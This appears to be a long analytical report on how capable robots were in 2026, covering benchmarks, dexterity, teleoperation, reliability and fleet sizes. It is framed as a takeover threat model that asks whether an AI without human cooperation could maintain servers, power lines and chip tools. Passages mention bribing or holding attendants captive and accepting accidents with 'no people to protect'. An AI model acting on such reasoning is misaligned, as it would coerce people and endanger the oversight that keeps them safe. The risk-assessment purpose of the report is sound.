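Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge tests robots in simulated houses on jobs that take several minutes and involve moving between rooms, finding things, and handling many objects. The *2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2025) set 50 household tasks and supplied an average of 200 demonstrations for each. The organizers ranked teams by their average success across the same 50 tasks, according to *Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents* (2025), so the robots were tested on chores that people had already demonstrated.

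The best team completed 12.4% of its attempts on versions of the tasks that the organizers had held back, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). With partial credit, it scored 26%. The team, a group of independent researchers, built its system on π0.5. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* reports that the team had almost solved some tasks, except from a few awkward starting positions, but that the robot failed all ten attempts at others.

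These results are a year old, and the newest open policies would probably beat them, judging by the RoboLab scores. Stanford's expanded contest, the *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), has 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations, and offers entrants π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 as starting points. Contestants still begin with about 200 demonstrations of every task, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a policy handles tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

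### Which tasks robots can do outside the laboratory

Benchmarks compare policies with one another, but they don't show how close robots are to doing real jobs. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey published in February 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, tried to assess this for 14 tasks from industry, homes and navigation. Rivière and Denain chose tasks that mattered economically, used skills with other applications, and had enough evidence to judge. For each task they reviewed demonstrations, papers and commercial use rather than running their own tests. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and graded the task on the best robot they could find, excluding robots under human control.

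| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
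| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a few places or under restrictions | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking and placing items of different weight and fragility; maneuvering underwater |

Rivière and Denain found that robots do well where the surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. A robot can be ten centimeters off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Picking items in a warehouse is harder than crossing a room, but a company can build the warehouse to suit the robot.

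They consider transfer the main obstacle to wider use and advise readers not to assume it until it has been shown. Most of the demonstrations they reviewed involved a robot fine-tuned for one task in one place. Physical Intelligence, for example, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but did not show it using a different key or unlocking a different door. The key task was one of a set of hard challenges. Their designer admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He also explains that a robot learns such a task after a person steers it through the task hundreds of times. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of the challenges and succeeded in about 52% of its attempts.

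Laundry and bedroom tidying were the exceptions. π0.5 learned to tidy from data collected in about 104 homes. In new homes, it did almost as well as a comparison model trained in those same homes, although it often failed on the first try. This result, from an open model, is the best evidence in the survey that training in enough different places can let a policy work in a new one.

π0.5 is the clearest case of an open model among the systems that Rivière and Denain graded. Figure's humanoids, Amazon's Vulcan warehouse arm, DYNA's towel-folding robots and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 all run on software that the companies keep to themselves. The grades therefore describe what the best-equipped companies could do in early 2026, and somebody starting from a downloaded policy would usually have been further behind. Some of the grades have probably risen since then, given how fast the RoboLab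 scores have.

### How this compares with the work that keeps an AI running

None of these tests includes replacing a server, repairing a power line or servicing a chip-making machine. Some of the tested tasks resemble parts of those jobs, most closely parts of replacing a server.

To replace a server, a robot would unplug some cables, slide a box of known shape out of a rack, and put a new one in. The nearest task in the Epoch AI survey is connecting the cables inside a PC, and no robot had attempted the whole of it. Parts of it look promising:

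- Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged and unplugged power, USB and network cables on the front of a computer.
- Another system inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each.
- CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed.

Data centers also have the advantage that made warehouse picking work. Their racks are much alike, and a company could redesign them with connectors that are easier for robots to handle. A robot that had practiced on one rack would need to generalize only a little to work on the next, so replacing servers may well be the first of the three jobs that robots can take over.

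Power lines are less promising. Robots already inspect them commercially, but Rivière and Denain class this as navigation, because the robot only has to travel along the line and record it. To mend a line, a robot might have to clear a fallen tree, haul up a heavy cable, and join the broken ends in bad weather. Nobody can redesign the site in advance, and no two storms do quite the same damage. RoboLab-120 would not reveal whether a policy could cope, since it has no tasks with cables or other flexible objects and few that depend on careful control of force. (Whether robots have the hands for such work is a separate problem.)

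Servicing a chip-making machine requires precision as well as transfer. *LM-X* reports the closest result among these tests. After training on the task, its model succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fit a part with two small screw tips that had to line up to within millimeters. Chip-making machines have far tighter tolerances, and a robot that got one repair in five wrong could wreck a machine that the AI had no means of replacing. Taking such a machine apart and reassembling it also involves many tools and a long sequence of steps. The closest comparison in Rivière and Denain's survey is furniture assembly, where the best robot held planks of a single type in place while a person drove in the screws.

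Demonstrations could partly make up for a policy's failure to transfer to new settings. Nine hours of recordings is cheap, so an AI that paid people to make them could cover every routine job in a data center or substation, and perhaps the more common repairs. But a power grid or chip factory that runs for years will have some faults that have never happened before, and nobody could have recorded how to repair them.

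## Are robots held back more by their control software or by their bodies?

A downloaded policy can fix failures caused by a robot's control software, but not those caused by its body. If a robot drops a bolt because its policy sent the gripper to the wrong place, a better policy solves the problem on every robot of that type, but a new policy won't help if the robot's fingers are too weak to turn the bolt. How much open policies reduce the physical-actuation bottleneck therefore depends on whether robots fail mainly because of their software or their bodies.

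### The case for software

In her debate with Lee, Cotra compared humanoids to driverless cars, which she thinks were also held back more by software than by hardware. The RoboLab scores give her some support. Every policy on NVIDIA's leaderboard attempts the same simulated tasks, but success rates range from 3.4% to 86.0%, the score for AMP1. The simulated arm was evidently capable of most of the tasks even when weaker policies failed at them. But these tests are easy on the hardware, because picking and placing is what a simple gripper does best and simulated motors never wear out.

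If software is the limit, one reason may be that developers have trained robot policies with relatively little compute. Epoch AI found that as of August 2025 the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. That figure includes the compute used to train the language and vision models on which many robot policies build, so robot-specific training used even less. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, it was about a sixth of the total.

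Many of the strongest robot systems come from companies that also build much larger models, so they could have used more compute. Epoch AI infers that they had no good way to use it, mainly because they had too little robot data, though it says hardware may be part of the reason. It adds that if the data shortage eased, these companies would already own the computers for far larger training runs, and robots might improve quickly.

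More data seems to help. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, found that performance rose predictably with the amount and variety of training data, and that a broadly trained policy needed far fewer examples to learn a new task. According to The Decoder, Xiaomi found that more data helped its own model more than a bigger network or more compute did. Some developers are trying to do without real recordings. Ai2, an American research institute, trained its open MolmoBot models entirely in simulation.

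A shortage of data is partly caused by a shortage of hardware, though. Recording a robot requires having one, and the recording can only include touch if the robot's hand has touch sensors.

### Brooks on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, built a case against humanoids on this last point. In September 2025 he published *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, which calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. (His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are on the way.) His argument has four steps:

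1. Training on huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture each of them. Speech recognition, for example, relies on processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve whatever a listener needs.
2. Nobody has comparable ways to record touch, store it, send it somewhere else and play it back.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. A robot that learns from videos of people's hands is therefore missing the data it most needs.

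For the third step, Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box and fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, but she eventually lights one, taking about four times as long. The videos suggest that losing fingertip touch can make a fiddly task slow without making it impossible, and an AI with plenty of robots might accept slow work. They don't show what a hand with no feeling could do, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

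The fourth step has held up less well. NVIDIA trained a policy on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, then on a small amount of matched data from people and robots. Its average success with a 22-joint robot hand was 54% higher than that of a policy without the video training, so video can teach a robot some dexterity. Brooks also pointed to a list of fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old could do, as a sign of how much robots couldn't do. Physical Intelligence's robots have since succeeded at these challenges about half the time.

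There is better evidence for a narrower version of Brooks's claim, that the right kind of data matters more than the amount. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei 2026), a survey of the field up to November, describes a model, Liber-0, that learned more from 10,000 hours of sensor-glove recordings than from two million hours of web video. Touch data does not yet have a standard format as images do, and Pei finds that touch sensors differ so much from one hand to another that developers struggle to reuse the data.

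### Robot hands in 2026

Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an article on why smarter AI would not solve robotics by itself, makes a similar case with figures for strength and touch. Some of those figures come from old designs, and robot hands have changed a great deal since.

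| | Human hand | Robot hands that Inference Magazine cites | Newer robot hands in Pei's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load one hand can hold | About 20 kg for an average man | 4 kg (Shadow), 9 kg (NASA's Robonaut 2) | 30 kg (Linkerbot O30) |
| Touch sensors | About 17,000 | 17 and 94 | 1,140 (PaXini DexH13), 1,500 (Xiaomi) |

Robot hands have closed the gap in strength according to published figures, but the newer figures come from the manufacturers, and a hand that can carry a heavy bucket may still have a weak pinch. Sharpa says its latest hand can exert 20 newtons at the fingertip, roughly the weight of a two-liter bottle of water. Prices have also fallen. The Shadow hand costs more than $100,000, while Unitree's Dex5-S, with 22 independently driven joints, costs about $6,500.

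People still have more than ten times as many touch receptors as the best of these hands has sensors. The practical difference may be smaller, because many tasks need only a few well-placed sensors. Pei describes an experiment in which a Shadow hand kept 93% of its performance after its sensors were cut from 92 to 21. Ordinary vision-language-action models take no touch readings, which is a bigger obstacle for anyone starting from a downloaded policy. Somebody would have to train such a model before it could use any of Xiaomi's 1,500 sensors.

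Heat is harder to get rid of. A dexterous hand needs about 16 to 20 small motors, and heat has little room to escape when they are inside the fingers and palm. A motor holding a heavy object in place does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat. Some designers put the motors in the forearm and use tendons to pull the fingers, as forearm muscles do in the human body. This allows bigger motors, but the tendons rub, stretch and go slack, and someone has to keep adjusting them.

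Pei concludes that durability now limits robot hands more than the number of joints does. Companies that install robots say some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. The makers of leading hands claim 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, but a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day, so a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months. Pei warns against treating this as a replacement schedule, because the makers' test loads may differ from the loads in a warehouse.

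Robots that move around also need batteries, which Rivière and Denain say limit the best four-legged robots to two hours of operation. That matters little for an arm on a factory floor but a lot for a robot repairing a power line in the hills.

### Why better bodies take physical trials

A very capable AI might design better hands itself. Inference Magazine considers how much of that work depends on intelligence, using examples from projects funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One group is developing an artificial skin from a material that conducts more electricity when pressed harder. Another is making a rubbery artificial muscle that contracts when current flows through it but still needs a very high voltage. Others are trying to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets.

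AI could help with all of these by suggesting materials, modeling their behavior and choosing where to put the sensors. Somebody would still have to make the skin and test whether it survives a month of hard use, because simulations predict wear imperfectly. Inference Magazine therefore expects AI to reduce the rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them, so the speed of making prototypes would limit progress.

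The article recognizes that the crux is how good simulations of physics can get. If an AI could predict friction and fatigue accurately enough, it could do most of the design on a computer and build only the best candidates. Until then it needs laboratories, where people currently do the physical work. An AI that could count on human cooperation for a few more years could buy better robots from companies, but one that lost this cooperation early would have to run its trials with the robots it already had.

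### The teleoperation test

A simple way to test whether a robot's software or its body is holding it back is to let a person steer it. If the person can do a task through the robot, the body is good enough and the policy is the limitation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the body may be inadequate, the person may lack practice, or the controls may be clumsy.

PhAIL, a benchmark Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, includes the cleanest version of this test. The task was to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. People working with their bare hands moved 1,331 items an hour. People steering a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moved 330. The best open policy on the same arm, π0.5, moved 64. It moved only 48.5% of the items before time ran out, while the people steering the robot moved all of them.

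The gap between a person's bare hands and the policy is a factor of about 21. The gap between bare hands and a person steering the robot is a factor of four, and the gap between that person and the policy is another factor of five. Part of the first gap must come from the steering controls, so the body's share is probably less than four. A later analysis in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) counted each lost item as taking four minutes, the maximum it allowed. By that measure, the best policies were about seven times slower than a person steering the same arm.

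At least for this task, then, software is the larger limit. Some of the details also suggest this. When Positronic moved a camera so that one bin hid part of the other, the share of items that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 completed fell by 22 percentage points. PhAIL's organizers say a human operator wouldn't notice the camera change. The policies also did best with spoons, for which they had nearly six hours of training recordings, and much worse with scissors and batteries, for which they had under three, though spoons may simply be easier to pick up. Positronic fine-tuned all the policies with standard settings, and newer policies have come out since, so the gap may well be smaller now.

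Humanoids show the same pattern, though the evidence is less precise. Unitree has published more than 1,400 recordings of people doing tasks through its G1, including pouring liquids, folding towels and packing cameras, according to the data company Centific. The G1's body must also be able to do the RoboColosseum tasks that every open policy failed, because the policies were trained on demonstrations of those tasks. But a collection of recordings doesn't show how many attempts people discarded.

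Robot hands can fail often at fitting parts together, even when a person steers them. In *DEX-Mouse* (2026), eight people steered a robot hand with three different sets of controls. Depending on the controls, they succeeded in 62.5% to 80% of attempts at picking something up and placing it, 45% to 60% of attempts at hammering, and 2.5% to 17.5% of attempts at putting a peg in a hole. Even a better policy would have few successes to learn from if it were trained on recordings of the peg attempts.

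Better controls and more practice can recover a lot of this. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) tested people on meshing gears. With ordinary force tracking, novices succeeded 28% of the time and experienced operators 80%. With controls that adjusted the grip better, the figures rose to 44% and 90%. Practice made more difference than the controls did, and the hardware was good enough for nine successes in ten. Experienced operators made only ten attempts with each set of controls, so their ten-point gain amounts to one extra success.

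In a more extreme case described by Pei, people using a camera-based system to control a robot hand never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. Such systems give the operator no sense of force. According to The Robot Report, operators who can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably move slowly and overcorrect, and robots then learn these habits from the recordings. A robot's failure under teleoperation is therefore weak evidence that its body is at fault. However, all these tests involve short jobs at a bench, so they don't show whether the body could get through a longer one. For example, a robot's hands might overheat halfway through rebuilding a pump even if a person could use them to mesh two gears.

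### Could an AI steer the robots itself?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied the teleoperation test to very capable AI in a comment under Inference Magazine's article. He supposed that there had been an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI until it is far better than people at most things. People can learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot fairly well in hours. Byrnes argued that such an AI should learn at least as well, so "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". The AI could steer the robots without first spending years on robotics research.

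For PhAIL's arm, this would mean 330 items an hour instead of 64. An AI might do even better, because it would not need controls made for people. It could read the robot's force and touch sensors directly, while a person at a screen usually can't feel what the robot touches. Human performance by teleoperation is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the robot's body can do than to an upper bound.

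Byrnes also suspected that teleoperated robots are cheaper and more capable than people who study autonomous robots tend to think. He was tentative, having relied on a brief look and an old video of a teleoperated robot cleaning a messy house. The cheap hands in Pei's survey fit his impression of price, but they don't last long, which fits his view less well, and a skilled operator would only partly help with that.

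More basically, Byrnes builds his conclusion into his premise. He wrote that if AI systems couldn't learn to use a new robot better than people can, "that was not a true intelligence explosion". That may be a reasonable use of the term, but an AI could conceivably be far better than people at research, programming and persuasion while still needing a lot of practice to control a hand, and such an AI would be dangerous enough to matter here.

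Speed is another obstacle. Michael explains in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) that a humanoid has to adjust its joints hundreds to thousands of times a second to stay upright. General-purpose models can operate simple robots but are a long way from adjusting joints that quickly. Michael thinks they will more likely make the larger decisions while smaller policies control the movements. An AI that worked this way could use open policies for those movements.

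General-purpose models seem to be getting better at controlling robots, and not only in RoboLab's simulations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that one of the company's general-purpose models completed a set of robot tasks by itself 20 times faster than the previous human record (Clark, 2026). He attributes this to making the models more capable in general. Michael is more cautious, noting that AI coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, perhaps because the field can't advance much without new real-world data.

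### Making do with poor hands

Robots may not need hands as good as ours if the things they handle are made easier to grip. Brooks's own essay describes a precedent for the bigger knobs Lee mentioned in his debate with Cotra. Many warehouse robots still pick things up with crude suction cups, and over the years the soft packaging for home deliveries has changed along with the cups so that robots can grip it more easily.

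Research on hand design gives Lee some further support. Xiaomi analyzed 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 independently driven joints gripped objects securely 15–38% more often, on average, than hands with 6 to 15. That advantage is real, but it is a modest one to give up when some six-joint hands cost under $1,000. A review of 125 papers, which Pei also cites, concluded that copying the human hand doesn't help a robot move an object around within its grip. Both findings concern handling objects, so they are weak evidence about jobs such as feeling for a loose wire behind a panel.

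Redesigning the machinery is physical work too. If people do it while automating their factories and power stations, an AI would inherit equipment that suits its robots. Otherwise, the robots would have to refit the equipment with the same poor hands that made the refit necessary. Lee also assumed that the robots would be cheap and reliable. Bigger knobs can compensate for clumsy fingers, but not for a hand that breaks after 50 heavy grasps.

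## How reliable must robots be to work without people?

A robot that can do a job still needs a person's help if it keeps getting stuck. Roboticists track this with the intervention rate, the number of times per task or per hour that someone must help, reset or repair a robot. To work without people, robots would need a rate so low that other robots could handle any failures. Small differences in success rate matter a great deal because errors accumulate over a long job, and even rare errors happen many times a day in a large fleet.

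### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the robot gets no second chance at any of them. It then finishes the job with probability pⁿ:

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next, which is often too optimistic. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of putting mugs away in a cabinet, where a robot may have to open the cabinet before it picks up a mug. As of July 2026, no policy NVIDIA had tested could complete more than four complex subtasks.

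Retrying failed steps makes a robot much more likely to finish a job. If a robot detects a fraction d of its failures and gets one more attempt at each, its success rate on a step rises from p to p + (1 − p)dp. A robot that starts at 95% and detects every failure reaches 99.75% per step, and finishes a ten-step job 98% of the time instead of 60%. If it detects only 80% of its failures, it still finishes 89% of the time, about as often as a robot that gets 99% of steps right and never checks its work.

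So noticing failures may be as valuable as avoiding them, and general-purpose models are getting better at noticing them. Anthropic had such models supervise a vision-language-action model and found that newer supervisors were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. Overall, the robot still did slightly worse with supervision than without it, although supervision helped on tasks the vision-language-action model couldn't do by itself.

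Robots can't recover from some failures by trying again. In Arkhangelskiy's tests of robots moving items between bins, π0.5 dropped 4.2% of items where it couldn't reach them. At that rate, even with unlimited retries after other failures, it would move ten items without losing any only about 65% of the time. A retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt, such as a blocked camera.

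### From success rates to people

Take a robot that works 20 hours a day on one-minute tasks, which makes 1,200 tasks a day. At a 99% success rate, it needs 12 interventions. If each takes five minutes, the robot uses up an hour of somebody's day, so one person on an eight-hour shift can serve eight robots. A million robots would need 125,000 people. The same sum for other success rates gives:

| Success on each task | Interventions per robot per day | Robots per attendant | Attendants for a million robots |
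|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 1.6 | 625,000 |
| 99% | 12 | 8 | 125,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 80 | 12,500 |
| 99.99% | 0.12 | 800 | 1,250 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the number of human attendants needed by ten. Two extra nines would shrink a workforce the size of a city to one small enough for an AI to bribe or hold captive.

For most real work these figures are too low, because they include little beyond the five minutes of help. If the robots were scattered across the countryside and each intervention required an hour's travel, the 12,500 attendants at 99.9% would become 162,500. Failures also happen at irregular intervals, so some attendants would be waiting while others had a queue. A robot that jams on an assembly line can stop every machine after it, and a factory might keep a person standing by to prevent that. The figures also exclude the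 people who repair robots and make the spare parts.

The figures could be too high because some failures need no attention and other robots could handle some of the rest. If robots could clear nine in ten stoppages, the number of people needed would fall tenfold, just as it would if robots failed a tenth as often. But the remaining stoppages would presumably be the hard ones and take more than five minutes each.

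### Measured records

Robot policies that anyone can download do badly in independent tests. In the PhAIL tests, π0.5 ran for an average of 4.0 minutes between failures or requests for help, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 ran for 3.9 minutes. If each intervention took five minutes, one attendant could not keep up with one robot.

The four-minute figure makes the robots seem less capable than they were. Arkhangelskiy found that the time between failures rises when the test allows longer runs, so the figure partly reflects the test's rules. Most runs ended because time ran out, and the operator had to stop π0.5 for safety in only 4–5% of them. Slowness matters less than breakdowns to an owner with many robots. But the drops were real failures, because someone has to pick up a spoon that falls on the floor.

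*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides a better record, from 96 robots training together. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. Faults took up 1.3% of the robots' total time, or roughly 27 minutes per fault. These were system interruptions rather than failed tasks, and people were on hand throughout to reset the robots' workspaces.

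Warehouse picking is further along. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put its reliability above 99% and possibly at 99.9%, which would correspond to between 8 and 80 robots per attendant in the table above. Even in warehouses, though, robots still need people. Amazon's Vulcan calls for a person when it meets an item it can't handle, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch to each container before it can start unloading.

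### What companies claim

Companies report higher figures for their own robots, usually without enough detail to work out how many people they needed.

DYNA's result is the most informative. Rivière and Denain cite the company's claim that a robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. The robot must have folded about five napkins badly, but that didn't stop it from starting the next one, so success rates and intervention rates can be quite different. If a robot overtightened five bolts in a power station, someone would have more work to do to fix the mistakes.

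IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports a longer run, in which a G2 robot from the Chinese company AgiBot worked for 140 continuous hours on a consumer electronics line with a 99.9% success rate. Nearly six days of continuous work is impressive for a robot, though it is still a short time by factory standards.

Figure's humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture to within five millimeters. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. The company's targets were to load all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no interventions in a shift, but it has not published the results. At the pace these totals imply, a robot that only just met the accuracy target would load parts wrongly about twice in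 every ten-hour shift. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the target of no interventions.

Success rates are lower for harder assembly tasks. Xiaomi's humanoid, which threads nuts onto pins in a car factory, succeeded 90.2% of the time while keeping up with a line that makes a car every 76 seconds, according to the website Live in the Future. At that rate, it would fail nearly 40 times in an eight-hour shift.

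Agility Robotics has disclosed the most about what humanoids cost to keep running, because it had to file financial documents before going public. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that its Digit robots have worked a total of more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. The company assumes that a Digit will last five years. The investor Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, calculates that each robot must work about 330 hours a month to be as cheap as warehouse staff, or nearly 20,000 hours over five years. The whole fleet has therefore worked about as many hours as three robots would need to work in their lifetimes. Agility also wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, and Sankar suspects that some of its older robots went out of service early.

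### Repair and batteries

Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year servicing each robot, a tenth of what it costs to build one, according to Sankar. If half of that pays for technicians at $50 an hour, each robot would need 150 hours of technician time a year, and a million robots would need about 75,000 full-time technicians. That is six times the number of attendants they would need at 99.9% reliability. The split between labor and parts is a guess, but the estimate suggests that once robots rarely fail at their tasks, most of the people still looking after them will be technicians.

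Redesign can remove some of this work. At BMW, the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part, because it packs many moving parts into a small space and has trouble shedding heat. For its next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

Batteries are less of a problem for this condition than they seem, because charging doesn't take up a person's time. Digit works for two to three hours on a charge under heavy use, or up to eight hours on lighter tasks, according to the research firm Sacra, and then walks to a charging dock by itself. Rivière and Denain estimate that wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. Charging does take up the robots' time, so an owner needs more of them.

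### Driverless cars and delivery robots

Driverless cars show how long the final gains in reliability can take. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee recalled that Waymo's software was already handling 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier. People thought they could extrapolate to when it would reach 99.99%, but that date turned out to be very hard to predict.

Part of the reason is that rare failures are hard to find. At 99% reliability, an engineer sees about one failure in every hundred cases, and at 99.99%, about one in every ten thousand, so each improvement takes far more driving to make and check. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive attempts without a failure. For less than once in ten thousand, the tester needs about 30,000. Very few of the robot tests described so far come near either number.

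Waymo's large commercial service still employs people to help its cars. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends them a question when its software is uncertain, and the software can accept or reject the answer. The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants provided less than two minutes of help per ride, even if they were never idle. At the same ratio, a million vehicles would need about 23,000 assistants on duty at once.

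*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven self-driving companies he asked refused to say how often people step in to help their cars. Several said that a car that can't reach a remote assistant in time will often pull over and stop. Assistants can also introduce errors. In one case, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

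An AI might not need people for this kind of help, because answering a car's questions requires no physical work. Even if AI systems could replace Waymo's 70 assistants, the company would still need people to clean the cars, change their tires and collect the ones that broke down. The delay might also be shorter for an AI than it was for Waymo, which had to be very reliable before it could remove the driver because a mistake could kill someone. An AI with no people to protect could tolerate far more accidents, provided that it could replace what it broke.

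Starship's sidewalk robots don't have this safety burden because they weigh little and move at walking pace, but they have also spread slowly. Wheeled delivery robots are generally reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road, according to Rivière and Denain. Someone then has to go and find the robot, even if freeing it takes only a few seconds.

### Can robots learn from their own failures?

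A fleet meets rare failures sooner than a single robot does, and anyone who has a policy's weights can train it on what the fleet records. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tried this with π0, the open model that completes only one RoboLab task in twenty. The method works as follows:

1. People demonstrate a task, and the developers fine-tune π0 on the recordings. People then correct the robots as they practice, which gives a second round of training data.
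2. The robots work by themselves. Operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but no longer show the robots what to do.
3. After a failure, software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before things went wrong. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments that looked similar.
4. Further training concentrates on what the successful robots did at those moments, and the improved policy goes back to every robot.

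When one robot fails, the training can thus turn to another robot's success. With 96 robots learning to package phones, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The final rates across five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. These came from 120 attempts at each task on two robots that had supplied no training data. Larger fleets generally did better, as *SOP* (2026) also found in a smaller comparison of one robot with four. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different method on 16 robots and averaged 95% over eight tasks, including some that took three to five minutes, such as brewing tea. Its robots also learned from human interventions.

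For phone packaging, this cut the number of failures by a factor of twelve, slightly more than an extra nine of reliability. A weak open policy can therefore become fairly reliable at a particular job within a fleet that practices it. But this doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the best of the five results was 119 successes in 120 attempts, and a robot with a true success rate of only about 95% could occasionally do that well. At 95%, the robots would need 625,000 attendants, compared with 12,500 at 99.9%.

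The robots also needed people to reset the scene and judge the results. A factory could do without some of this help, since the next phone arrives automatically and a general-purpose model might learn to tell a well-packed box from a bad one. Practicing repairs for rare faults in a power station is harder, because somebody would have to break the equipment on purpose.

Practice won't stop motors from wearing out, either, though software can sometimes work around the damage. Rivière and Denain describe a policy, demonstrated by the robotics company SkildAI, that adapts when a motor jams or a limb breaks. A damaged robot with such a policy could finish its shift or reach a workshop, but a person or another robot would still have to fit the new part.

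## How many robots are there, and how fast could the number grow?

Robots could keep one another running only if there were enough of them, in enough places. Suppose again that 30 million people sustain today's AI systems. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works as many hours as three and a half people with 40-hour weeks. Replacing all 30 million people would then take about 9 million robots working at human speed, or about 43 million working at a fifth of that speed. The real number would be higher because the work is spread across many places.

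### Industrial arms and humanoids

Most factory robots are industrial arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Since the total rose by only about 400,000, roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year.

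Five million is more than half of the smaller target, but these arms are bolted in place. Most repeat a programmed movement inside a fixed cell, and designing the cell can cost several times as much as the arm. Businesses also buy robots that move around. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Most of these carry goods and have nothing like a hand.

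Humanoids can at least travel to the work and pick up a tool when they get there. Nobody agrees on how many exist, though. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | By AgiBot | By Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
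| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | not given | not given |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (China only) | not given | not given |

The first three are market research firms. Their figures appear in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and Koetsier's summary, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The last two are Chinese industry bodies. Their totals come from ChinaTechNews (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

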